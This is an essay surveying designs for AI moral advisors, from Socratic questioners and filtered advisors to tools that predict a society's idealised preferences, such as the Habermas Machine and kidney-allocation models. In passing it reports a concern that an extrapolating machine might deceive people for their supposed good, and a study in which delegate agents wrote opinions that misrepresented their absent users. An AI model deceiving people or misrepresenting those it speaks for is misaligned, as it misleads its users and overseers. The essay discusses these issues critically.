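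A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home consults Lara and Deckers's assistant, which first asks what she is inclined to do. She says she will keep him at home, because a good daughter doesn't abandon her father. The assistant asks what she means by "abandon", and she says leaving him for other people to look after. It asks whether her brother abandoned him by leaving him for her to look after. She answers that her brother has a job, then remembers that she has one too. When she says people in care homes are miserable, the assistant asks how she knows, and she realises she is thinking of one great-aunt. It mentions that she has slept for four hours and doesn't have to decide tonight. She decides to ask her father what he wants and her brother to look after him every second weekend, and the assistant helps her plan both conversations.

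The advisor gave her facts she had no time to collect and a clear answer within minutes. But when she disliked the answer, she could reverse it by changing the list of principles, without having to explain why she wanted the new one. The assistant led her to notice her double standard, one of the faults that stepping back can reveal. But it gave her no information about the home on Mill Lane, and she still doesn't know whether she may move him there.

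### Several advisors with different outlooks

Volkman and Gabriels propose AI mentors, each trained on the texts of one wisdom tradition and the commentaries on them. The mentors would debate each other and the user, who would have to decide what to make of the arguments. Volkman and Gabriels compare the transcript to a book that keeps growing, with the user as co-author and editor.

A Confucian mentor might tell the woman that caring for a parent is central to a good life, while a Stoic might ask which parts of the situation are under her control. Unlike Lara and Deckers's assistant, either mentor may give her a verdict, but she can't simply obey if the verdicts conflict.

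Developers could build the system one mentor at a time. Volkman and Gabriels thought in 2023 that existing language models might already be good enough to do this, and cited a project that trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook its output for his writing. This is good evidence that a model can imitate a thinker's style, but weaker evidence that it can apply his outlook well to someone's family problems.

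Volkman and Gabriels concede that many competing mentors might make moral improvement harder, but they reply that philosophers are supposed to make things harder, because people become skilled by struggling with questions. That may suit a student with time to spare, but an exhausted woman with two children may give up or listen only to the mentor that agrees with her. Someone also has to choose which traditions the mentors represent, and a user who finds three religious mentors and one secular one may draw conclusions from the numbers.

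### Does the advisor only echo its user?

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) warns that an advisor working from the user's principles could become an echo chamber. If it only helps people follow principles they already hold, it can't do much for someone whose principles are bad. Volkman and Gabriels mention a similar criticism by Klincewicz, which implies that such a user might just become more consistently wrong.

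Giubilini and Savulescu reply that the advisor's answers would sometimes surprise the user. Suppose a man says he wants to do as much good as possible, and the advisor tells him to give half his income to charity. He may decide he has a duty to give only a third, or he may conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and look for another moral view. In either case, the advice has made him compare his principles with his judgments about cases, as people do when they seek reflective equilibrium.

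This is a good reply for a user who takes the surprise seriously. But the advisor gives the user no reason to change their principles rather than ignore the advice, and the woman in the invented exchange just added a principle that produced the answer she wanted. The advisor could do better by explaining how her principles led to its recommendation and asking what made her change them, which is part of what the Socratic assistant does.

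The objection also matters less for people whose principles are sound. Volkman and Gabriels point out that someone can have decent values and apply them badly, in which case better information and more consistency would help. Much ordinary wrongdoing may be like this, as when someone who cares about animals chooses eggs by the picture on the box without checking how the hens were kept.

### Who decides which principles are acceptable?

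An advisor that accepted any user's principles would help psychopaths as readily as anyone else, so Giubilini and Savulescu propose moral filters. A group of experts would set basic limits, such as not recommending killing or stealing, and users could follow their own principles within them.

Galatolo and colleagues object that deciding what to filter out is itself a moral stance, so people who disagree about morality will also disagree about the filters. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that liberal societies already enforce some basic rules, such as protecting people's lives, even on people who reject them. Societies can justify this by the need to live together peacefully, without first proving that the rules are objectively true.

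The answer works well for murder but less well for disputed cases. A filter against killing can't settle whether abortion is the kind of killing it should block, or whether doctors may help a dying patient end her life. In the slave-holding society imagined earlier, a filter against stealing might stop the advisor from telling anyone to help a slave escape, since the law there would count this as theft. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the advisor would be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, and want its makers to tell users this.

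Volkman and Gabriels argue that every auxiliary design discussed here faces a dilemma. If the machine is neutral about values, it can improve its users only a little. If it nudges them towards particular values, users who don't already hold those values must either obey it or carry on as before. This overlooks the possibility that the machine gives them reasons and they change their minds. But the dilemma does apply to a filter that blocks a request without explanation. Refusing to set any limits is also a moral choice, and arguably a worse one, so the sensible course is to keep the filters few and tell users what they are.

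### Can questions steer the user?

Lara and Deckers want algorithms that keep their assistant from favouring particular values or theories, but anyone who asks questions has to choose which ones to ask. The assistant in the invented exchange asked about the woman's brother, which made keeping her father at home look like an unfair burden. It could have asked who sat with her when she was ill as a child. She might then have felt a stronger duty to care for him, and she would still have believed the decision was her own. The order of the questions could matter too, since the order of cases easily influenced the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments.

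Some of the questions that Lara and Deckers suggest also contain claims. Asking a user whether she is aware that her assertion has no scientific basis tells her that it has none. Asking whether she knows that a value is uncommon may push her towards the majority, even though the design was supposed to leave her free of it. They also want the assistant to ask for a single ultimate criterion when a user justifies one action by its effect on everyone's happiness and another by respect for a person regardless of happiness. Many philosophers think that morality contains several principles that no master principle can unite, and would consider this demand a mistake.

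Lara and Deckers could reply that a question leaves the user more room than a verdict, because she can give an unexpected answer. The user also makes the opening proposal, so the machine doesn't set the topic. These are real advantages, but they don't make the assistant neutral. Its designers could reduce the steering by having it ask at least one question that favours each side, and by letting the user ask why it chose a question. Volkman and Gabriels's mentors avoid part of the problem because they aren't presented as neutral, so a user who knows that a mentor is Stoic can take that into account.

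People may also reach a good judgment but fail to act on it. Lara and Deckers concede that their assistant can't directly correct a weak will, though they hope good arguments and virtual-reality simulations of other people's lives would help. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest sensors that would warn users when their physical state makes them likely to act badly. They cite a study that linked low blood sugar to aggression between spouses.

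### AMAeval, a test of moral reasoning

Galatolo and colleagues complain that Lara and Deckers never say which patterns of reasoning an assistant should follow. They propose some and test whether language models can produce them. Their framework starts with a description q of a moral dilemma and a set of abstract values, such as loyalty. In slightly simplified notation, the assistant has to work out four things:

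- R(q) = A, the set of actions a person could take in response to q.
- F(a) = C, the likely consequences of an action a.
- ψ(q, v) = p, the precept p that a value v supports in this situation, if it supports any.
- E(p, c), which is 1 if a consequence c satisfies the precept and 0 if it contradicts it.

The framework starts from values because Galatolo and colleagues doubt that any precept, such as "do not lie", holds in every situation. An abstract value can support different precepts in different situations.

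Suppose the value is loyalty. In the woman's situation, it might support the precept "do not leave a parent's daily care to strangers" or "make sure that a parent is safe and has company". Moving her father to a good home and visiting him often would violate the first precept but satisfy the second. Once the precept is fixed, the last step is a deduction. Getting from loyalty to a precept takes what logicians call abduction, which means reasoning back from a fact to something that would imply it. The machine starts from the premise that the woman is loyal and searches for a precept that would make her loyal if she followed it. Several precepts may qualify, and people who share a value can still disagree about what it requires, so this step matters most for reflection.

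The test, AMAeval, covers this abductive step and the final deductive one. Galatolo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version to write 40 dilemmas, along with actions, consequences and lines of reasoning. The values were authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, taken from a psychological theory of morality. Judges from a pool of eight people, all graduate students or above, rated the reasoning. They scored 200 derivations of precepts from 1 (unconvincing) to 4 (convincing), or marked the value as irrelevant. They also marked 1,090 applications of precepts as correct or incorrect, except for some that were badly generated.

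In one dilemma, Clara finds out that her father has been cheating elderly people. GPT-4o started from loyalty and derived the precept that loyalty should not come at the expense of justice. This derivation got the lowest score, probably because the precept only limits loyalty and doesn't specify what it requires.

AMAeval has two halves. In the static half, a model rates the existing reasoning, and the researchers compare its ratings with those of the human judges. In the dynamic half, the model writes its own reasoning, and a smaller model that the researchers trained on the human ratings decides whether it is good. The overall score is

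score = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × accuracy − 10 × (error ÷ 1.5).

F1 is a standard measure of agreement with the judges in the static half. Accuracy is the percentage of the model's own reasoning that passes in the dynamic half, and error is the average distance from the judges' ratings of the derivations. F1 and accuracy are averages over the abductive and deductive tasks, and a perfect score on either is 100.

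The best model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored 62.19. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 61.94, and the weakest model, a small version of Llama 3.2, scored 24.53. Larger models usually did better, but in three of the four model families the largest model scored lower than the second largest.

Nearly all the models did worse on the abductive step, deriving precepts, than on applying them. The best Qwen model's own reasoning passed 96.7% of the time when it applied precepts, but only 70.1% when it derived them. The gap was even wider when models rated existing reasoning. No model's ratings matched the human judges' on more than 42% of the derivations, while the best model's matched on about 71% of the applications. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a derivation could get any of five ratings and an application only two. Comparing the models' own reasoning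 is fairer, but the grading model matched the human judges on only 75% of test examples for each task. It was also a Qwen model, so its grades could have been biased towards reasoning in the style of other Qwen models.

Galatolo and colleagues tested only openly available models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, and left out those that reason at length before answering. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the chatbots people use now. The test also involves no users, so it can't measure whether anyone reflects better with a model's help. Under the framework, "the relevant moral authorities" can supply a population's values. An assistant could take its values from the woman's town, argue flawlessly from them to the town's verdict and get a high score, although this would be closer to tracking than to distancing.

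### Which manner suits a moral assistant?

Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, compared four personas by instructing five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to adopt them when talking to a user. A Socratic questioner probed the user's assumptions and refused to give direct answers. A guardian angel offered sympathy, and a rational counsellor weighed costs, benefits and universal principles. A virtue exemplar was meant to combine the strengths of the other three as the situation required.

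Each model discussed six dilemmas in each persona. In one, a pregnant woman learned that her fetus had Down syndrome, and in another, an employee discovered fraud at work. The researchers followed a script rather than recruiting real users. They described the dilemma, expressed reluctance or doubt, and then asked what the model would choose in the user's place. This produced 360 replies.

The lead researcher rated the replies in every conversation, and a student who didn't know the hypotheses also rated about a fifth of the conversations. They gave marks from 1 to 7 for supporting the user's autonomy, guiding her thinking, recognising her emotions, staying neutral about values, challenging her constructively and building a relationship. Wu and colleagues then multiplied each persona's average by a measure of balance, which is lower when a persona does well on some of the six qualities and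 badly on others.

| Persona | Average rating | Balance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue exemplar | 5.639 | 0.951 | 5.363 |
| Guardian angel | 5.917 | 0.822 | 4.864 |
| Socratic questioner | 5.950 | 0.773 | 4.599 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.022 | 0.777 | 3.125 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the virtue exemplar is the best all-round assistant. The Socratic questioner had the highest average score, and came third only because the researchers multiplied each average by a measure of balance. It did well at supporting autonomy and guiding thought, but poorly at recognising emotions. A designer who mainly wants to help people examine their intuitions could reasonably prefer it. The balance measure also seems to favour the virtue exemplar, because the researchers told models playing that persona to combine the qualities of the others.

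The ratings have weaknesses too. The researchers removed the names of personas and models from the transcripts, but a rater can easily recognise a persona that answers every question with another question. The two raters agreed less about the Socratic questioner than about any other persona. And a model earns higher marks for neutrality and autonomy by withholding its opinion, whether or not this would help the person asking.

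In the comparison, the guardian angel did best in the medical crises, where emotional support mattered, and the Socratic questioner did best with a successful professional who felt that life had lost its meaning. Wu and colleagues recommend that an assistant switch between personas, and that it stop challenging a user at once if she seems at risk of harming herself. That last recommendation doesn't depend on their scores, because someone in despair needs help before she needs her assumptions examined.

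### Measuring competence as well as answers

A chatbot can give an acceptable answer for a bad reason. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Tests often conflate the two. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author works, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision for which people should want evidence of competence before relying on a machine.

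The roadmap identifies three difficulties in measuring competence. The first is the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. A chatbot trained on thousands of advice columns might ask the woman an excellent question about her brother only because such questions often appear in those columns. The second is that a good moral decision depends on many considerations at once, including some that aren't moral. The third is pluralism, because people around the world use the same models and hold different moral views. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint.

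Haas and colleagues call for adversarial tests, which try to expose a model's failures, and confirmatory tests, which look for evidence of competence. In the care-home case, a tester could change the street the father lives on and check that the model's reasons stay the same, as they should. The tester could then have the father say that he would like to live in a home, which should change the model's reasons.

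*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) presents related tests and criticises earlier ones for giving models tidy stories in which the morally important facts stand out. The new tests assess whether a model can identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgment and notice when it needs more information. Noticing this is especially important for a questioner, because its main job is to ask for what is missing. A model could predict the majority's verdict on every care-home case and still fail to ask whether the father has said what he wants.

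*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports fairly encouraging results for eight models. Adding morally irrelevant noise to cases changed the number of relevant features the models listed, but had little effect on the moral content of the lists. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* notes, less reassuringly, that a model asked for advice on the same dilemma twice can give different judgments for different reasons. Both observations may be correct, because a model could identify the same features each time and still weigh them differently. This instability would be worse in an advisor that gives verdicts than in one that asks questions, since a person may even benefit from two different sets of good questions but would not be helped by two opposite verdicts.

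*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that current models lack moral competence in the strong sense, which requires motives and concern for others. An assistant can do without motives, such concern or moral agency, but it must reliably notice what matters in a case.

### The rules that developers write

Companies that sell chatbots also publish documents on how the chatbots should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *Governing AI through character* examines Anthropic's public texts and finds that they give Claude limited moral discretion. Claude may disagree in an open-minded way and refuse harmful requests, but the texts classify some other forms of disagreement as misalignment or deception.

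The study uses the term "moral compression" for the process behind such documents, in which the developer reduces many moral vocabularies, local disagreements and possible harms to a short principle, a label, a score or an ordered list. People or programs can then rank a model's answers against the principle, which makes training possible. But words such as "helpful", "honest" and "respectful" mean different things to different people and can conflict in a single case.

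Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to be helpful and to respect people's autonomy. When the woman asks whether she may move her father, being helpful might mean giving a clear recommendation, while respecting her autonomy might mean asking questions. Her father's autonomy matters too, and he isn't part of the conversation. The instruction alone doesn't determine whether the chatbot behaves like Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor or like Lara and Deckers's assistant. According to *Governing AI through character*, Anthropic often makes such judgments earlier, when it chooses the principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. Lara and Deckers wanted a system that nobody had given values in advance. A commercial chatbot trained this way doesn't meet that condition, even when it only asks questions.

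## Predicting what a society would prefer after reflection

Some researchers want machines to predict a society's idealised preferences, meaning what people would prefer if they were better informed, more consistent and less biased. Such a machine would still follow the society's moral preferences, but only after estimating how reflection would change them. The researchers hope to avoid two problems: a machine that copies public opinion also copies the public's mistakes, and a machine that only asks questions can't choose between two patients who need the same kidney.

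### A method for allocating kidneys

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) describe a transplant surgeon whose hospital woke him at 3 a.m. because a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a program that predicts what such a doctor, or the public, would choose without these handicaps.

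The researchers start by asking people which patient features should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not. The answers to the second question show what people themselves regard as bias. The team then clarifies the list, removes duplicates, adds features that ethicists have proposed, and checks the result with new participants. In early surveys, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count. Almost everyone thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant should count. Most also wanted smoking and drinking to count, but participants were divided over criminal records and the number of people who depend on the patient.

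People seem to be better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each one matters. The researchers therefore ask participants to choose between two patients when some features favour one and some favour the other. Participants can also flip a coin, which helps show which differences they consider too small to matter.

Machine learning then models each participant, showing which features influence that person's choices and how those features interact. For example, many people would favour a patient with five dependent children, but perhaps not if he had a conviction for child abuse. Because the program works with features that people named, an engineer can see what drove a prediction, which is much harder with a system that learns from raw text.

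The program must also correct the models for ignorance, confusion and bias:

- To measure ignorance, researchers give participants different amounts of information and see how their choices change. The program can then estimate what the poorly informed ones would have chosen if they had known more.
- To detect confusion, they vary the number of features on display. Someone who gives a feature great weight when nine are shown, but not when three are, may have lost track. They may also have had a good reason, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it is hard to tell.
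- To reduce bias, they leave out the features that people agree should not count. Since a postcode can reveal a patient's race or wealth, they also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of a kidney, and adjust the program if not.

Finally, the researchers can combine the individual models into a model of the group, which again requires them to choose a voting rule. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the result "artificial improved democracy". As of 2021, they had not tested all the corrections.

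### Who decides that a feature is a bias?

Suppose a much simpler model adds up points for two patients as follows.

| Patient | Extra years of life expected (1 point each) | Years on the waiting list (2 points each) | Dependent children (5 points each) | Total | Total without children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 2 | 26 | 16 |

The kidney goes to B if having children counts, but to A if the researchers treat the weight on having children as a bias and remove it. Researchers can't tell from the model which is right, because concern for children and prejudice against childless people could produce the same choices.

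This method is supposed to let survey participants decide which features are relevant, but they disagree about dependants. Researchers could remove a feature when a majority objects to it, or only when nearly everyone does, and A's life may depend on which rule they pick. Either rule also counts people's uncorrected opinions about what is relevant. Researchers could correct those opinions too, but they would need another list of biases.

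The method does better when people violate a standard they share. If nearly everyone agrees that wealth should not matter, but their choices favour the rich, removing the weight on wealth holds them to their own principles. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg emphasise that they want to help people apply their own standards without imposing different ones.

This is less reassuring in the slave-holding society imagined earlier. If surveyed, its free members might list being enslaved as a relevant feature, and the program would then keep it. Better information might change the minds of people who believe falsehoods about the enslaved, but not of those who know the truth and profit anyway. Researchers could rightly insist that an impartial judge would ignore who is free, but the answer would then come from their own moral requirement, not from what they had learned about the society's preferences.

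### The Marshall hypothesis

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the idea of correcting public opinion for ignorance from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), Marshall argued that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it shocking, unjust and unacceptable if they knew more. Public opinion mattered legally because the courts judged whether a punishment was cruel and unusual partly by society's "evolving standards of decency". In his 1976 dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*, Marshall maintained that the death penalty was unconstitutional.

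In *Marshall Hypotheses*, Cochran distinguishes three claims: that people who know more about the death penalty support it less, that giving people information turns them against it, and that information does not change the minds of those who support it as retribution.

Sarat and Vidmar (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, tested the hypothesis on a random sample of 181 adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, interviewed in 1975. Support for the death penalty fell after participants received information, particularly about its practical effects, but Bohm and colleagues noted in 1991 that the fall may not have been large enough to leave a majority opposed. Other early tests also gave mixed support. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe the hypothesis as confirmed, which is too strong. Marshall predicted that an informed public would reject the death penalty,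 and this study showed only that information can change opinions in a small sample from one college town.

Marshall's exception for retribution may explain much of the difficulty. Thomas, in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, links public support to two beliefs: that some crimes deserve death whatever the punishment achieves, and that executions deter criminals. Suppose 20% of a population supports the death penalty because of deterrence and another 50% because of retribution. Even if evidence convinces everyone in the first group that executions don't deter, half the population still supports them. To predict a majority against the death penalty, a machine would have to assume that reflection also changes people's views about what murderers deserve, which statistics about deterrence can't establish.

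People may also answer differently when they have better options. According to *The Misperception of Public Opinion Toward Capital Punishment*, support for the death penalty vanishes when people can choose life imprisonment without parole under certain conditions. Bigman and Gray found a similar change when they gave people the option of treating pedestrians equally. Researchers who want to know what an ideally informed public would choose therefore need to decide which options to offer as well as what information to provide.

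### Extrapolating the wishes of humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, applied the idea to everyone at once. He wanted to give a future superintelligent machine a goal that did not depend on people's present confusions. The machine would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together (LessWrong, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). It would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

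Researchers using the kidney method can give a few hundred people facts about transplants and observe the effect, but they can't check what humanity would want after growing up differently. Yudkowsky's conditions also allow people's values to change, not only their factual beliefs, so the prediction could be very unlike anything people want now. They would have little way to tell whether it was a deep insight or a mistake.

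*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises the related concern that the machine would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humans would approve of some well-meant deception. The paper proposes fixed requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no prediction of what people want could override. It argues that people with different values can accept these requirements because meeting them makes almost any goal easier to achieve. The requirements give present-day users some protection, but they also mean that part of the machine's ethics no longer comes from anyone's extrapolated wishes.

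### Letting people deliberate

Researchers can also ask people to reflect, or do some of the reflecting themselves, instead of predicting what reflection would produce. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that policymakers should consider preferences like those from the Moral Machine but not turn them directly into policy. They would seek a reflective equilibrium between public attitudes and ethical principles. In the kidney example, they might ask whether the preference for parents fits a principle that every patient's life matters equally and, if it doesn't, which of the two to revise.

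In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare this method with referendums on whether people's responsibility for their own ill health should affect their treatment. A referendum gives every voter a direct say, but its result doesn't show why people voted as they did. The method has since moved beyond philosophy journals. A job notice that Bauer (2026) posted describes a national research programme in Singapore that is named after collective reflective equilibrium and covers subjects such as pandemics and AI.

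Deliberative polls leave more of the reasoning to the public. James Fishkin, the political scientist who introduced them, surveys a representative sample, lets its members learn about an issue and discuss it in small groups, and then surveys them again. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that the result is still hypothetical for the whole population, since it estimates what everyone would think after doing the same. But the participants did think about the issue, so researchers don't have to guess how the discussion changed their minds.

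Deliberation can take a long time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 20-year process in which American patients, experts and advocates discussed new rules for allocating kidneys. After many rounds of feedback, they produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built an AI mediator, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to make deliberation faster. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports on experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

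Participants worked in groups of about five but did not talk to one another. Each spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model used these opinions to draft group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winners from the predicted rankings. Participants then ranked the statements themselves and criticised the top one. The machine used their criticisms to write new versions, and the participants voted again. The whole round took about 15 minutes.

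In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and was promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators were trained for the task but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine can replace an experienced mediator.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. After deliberation, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three main samples, the share of unanimous groups grew from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views was apparently not enough to raise it.

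The mediator's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of participants, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, perhaps because the majority had better arguments or because people wanted to agree.

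Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Participants could consider each other's reasons, but they heard no expert testimony and the machine did not check facts, so nobody corrected their factual mistakes. Marshall considered that kind of correction decisive.

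*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that training a machine to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussions steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is a good defence of some statements, but it doesn't explain why opinions would be better for having converged. A town would also score higher on agreement if its people became more united in thinking that daughters must nurse their parents.

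The 2026 essay on AI mediation considers how to include more people. A thousand residents could start in 100 groups of ten, and the AI could then look for agreement between groups, and later between clusters of groups. Participants could inspect the statements at each stage. The essay warns that larger groups might produce bland statements with little content, and suggests that AI could also supply reliable information before people deliberate. Tessler and colleagues tested only groups of up to five, so it is unknown whether the benefits would hold at this scale.

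### Different idealisations give different answers

More than one set of moral views can be "informed, consistent and unbiased". If the woman's neighbours judge her more harshly than they judge her brother, they could become consistent by excusing her or by blaming him. Their choice may depend on whose case they discuss first, since the order of cases can sway even philosophers' judgments. A machine that predicts the town's considered view has to assume an order, which its designers may choose without noticing.

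The same problem arises in allocating kidneys. *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* describes two arguments by John Harris about who should get scarce medical resources. The first is that everyone should have a fair innings, perhaps 70 or 80 years of life. The second is that people want the best chance of a long and good life for themselves, and that justice requires treating these claims equally. More information about transplants won't settle the question, because a well-informed person could accept the first argument and favour a 40-year-old over an 80-year-old, or accept the second and regard the weight on age as a bias.

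Yudkowsky's answer is to rely on the desires that converge. Kidney researchers could similarly run several plausible corrections and trust only the choices that hold under all of them. A patient's religion would probably be irrelevant in every version. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the machine can't give guidance on disputed cases, where people most want its help. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Revel and Pénigaud go further and argue that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to find it. They recommend treating an AI's summary of public views as a compass that suggests directions, never as a binding decision.

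If they are right, predicting a single idealised preference is a mistake, but comparing several can still be useful. If a hospital learned that the choice between A and B depended entirely on the question of dependants, it would know what its ethics committee needed to discuss.

### Why idealise preferences at all?

The philosopher David Enoch raised a different problem in 2005. We trust eyesight more in good light because objects exist whether or not we see them, and good light helps us see them as they are. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can similarly say that informed and impartial people are more likely to discover them. But someone who thinks that preferences themselves make things right needs another reason to let the imaginary preferences of better-informed people overrule the ones people actually have. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) finds a similar assumption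 in Yudkowsky's proposal, which gives a hypothetical state of humanity precedence over the preferences people express now.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg avoid the objection by treating the judgments of ideal observers as evidence of what is right, not as what makes it right, and they accept that ideal observers might sometimes be wrong. This is reasonable, but it commits them to showing that the corrections bring people closer to the truth. Removing ignorance probably does, but this is harder to show for a correction that rests on a disputed moral view, such as removing the weight on children.

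Someone who doubts that there are independent moral facts can reply that people don't want their choices to rest on mistakes. A surgeon would be horrified to learn that he had chosen a patient because he misread a chart. His informed preference matters to him because he already cares about getting such things right. This reply works well for factual errors and biases that people disown, but less well for changes they would resist, such as becoming impartial between their own father and a stranger.

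Predicting what people would prefer after reflection also weakens some of the arguments for following public opinion. People can claim a say in how a machine treats them, but they did not cast the votes that a model attributes to better-informed versions of them. Buyers may accept a car that matches their current preferences, but they won't accept one because they would have liked it after a month of study. The more a machine corrects public opinion, the more its decisions must be justified by the quality of those corrections instead of by the public's consent.

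### A prediction does not do a person's reflecting

Suppose a program correctly predicts that the woman would move her father into a care home if she thought carefully for a month, and it tells her so tonight. She now knows what she would conclude, but she has not done the reasoning that would lead her there. If her father asks why she is sending him away, she can only tell him that a program predicted she would decide to.

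Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the program to help the person who decides, not replace him. If it agrees with the surgeon, he can be more confident, and if it disagrees, he has a reason to think again or ask an ethics committee. Used this way, a prediction can help him step back from his intuitions, especially if the program shows which feature of the case determined its prediction. At 3 a.m., though, the surgeon has almost no time to think again, and a tired doctor may simply follow the program. He would benefit more from comparing his judgments with its predictions during the day, on closed cases.

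Predictions can also misrepresent the person. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of absent users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions from them. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more similar to one another than opinions written after an interview on the topic, averaging 0.745 compared with 0.649 on a measure where identical texts score 1. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer notes about a user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

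The comparison included only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. But the results suggest that some agents expressed the language model's usual view instead of their users'. A society that relied on such agents might seem to agree on a question its members had not considered. The Habermas Machine is safer in this respect, because participants read the statements and vote on them after the machine has predicted their preferences.

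*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system that discusses a user's values with them before modeling their preferences, on the grounds that people often form preferences by reflecting instead of having them ready in advance. This discussion takes up time that the agents on Habermolt were meant to save. It may not be worthwhile for every rule in a kidney program, since a patient mainly needs the rule to be fair. But the woman has to explain her decision to her father and live with it, so she has more reason to work through the questions herself.

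## What each aim does to moral autonomy

A person has moral autonomy if she governs her conduct by moral judgments that are her own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a judgment someone's own, and the answer determines whether a machine reduces the woman's autonomy by telling her what her town thinks, and whether it increases her autonomy by asking her questions. This section uses three of their accounts, which give different results for each kind of machine.

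### Three accounts of autonomy

On the reflective-endorsement account, a judgment is a person's own if she would stand by it after thinking it over. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed views of this kind in the 1970s. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. When he takes it, he acts on a desire he rejects, unlike an addict who is content with his craving.

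On this account, the origin of a judgment doesn't matter. The woman can follow the town survey autonomously if she has thought about it and wants to live by standards she shares with her neighbours, but not if she follows it out of fear of gossip and wishes she didn't care. Tracking is compatible with autonomy, but it does nothing to encourage the necessary reflection. Distancing does encourage it, though she may not finish reflecting. An hour of questions could leave her unable to stand by her old belief and with nothing to replace it.

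Critics reply that people can endorse almost anything if their training was thorough enough. If the town taught her that a daughter's exhaustion doesn't matter, and to be proud of thinking so, her endorsement has the same source as her intuition.

On the reasons-responsiveness account, a judgment is a person's own if she would change it when she had good reason to. Susan Wolf has defended a related view of moral responsibility. The woman passes this test if she would reconsider on learning that her father wanted to move, even if she has never reflected on her belief. Tracking does badly if she simply obeys the machine, because her conduct then depends on a survey whose respondents knew nothing about her father. It does better if she treats the survey as a sign that she may have overlooked something. Distancing does well if the questions bring up facts that matter, and badly if she changes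 her mind only because of the order of the questions.

On relational accounts, a person's autonomy also depends on how other people treat her. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar published an influential collection on the subject in 2000. On weaker accounts, people need support from others to develop the confidence to judge for themselves. On stronger ones, a person is not autonomous while others can punish her for choosing differently, whatever she thinks of their power over her.

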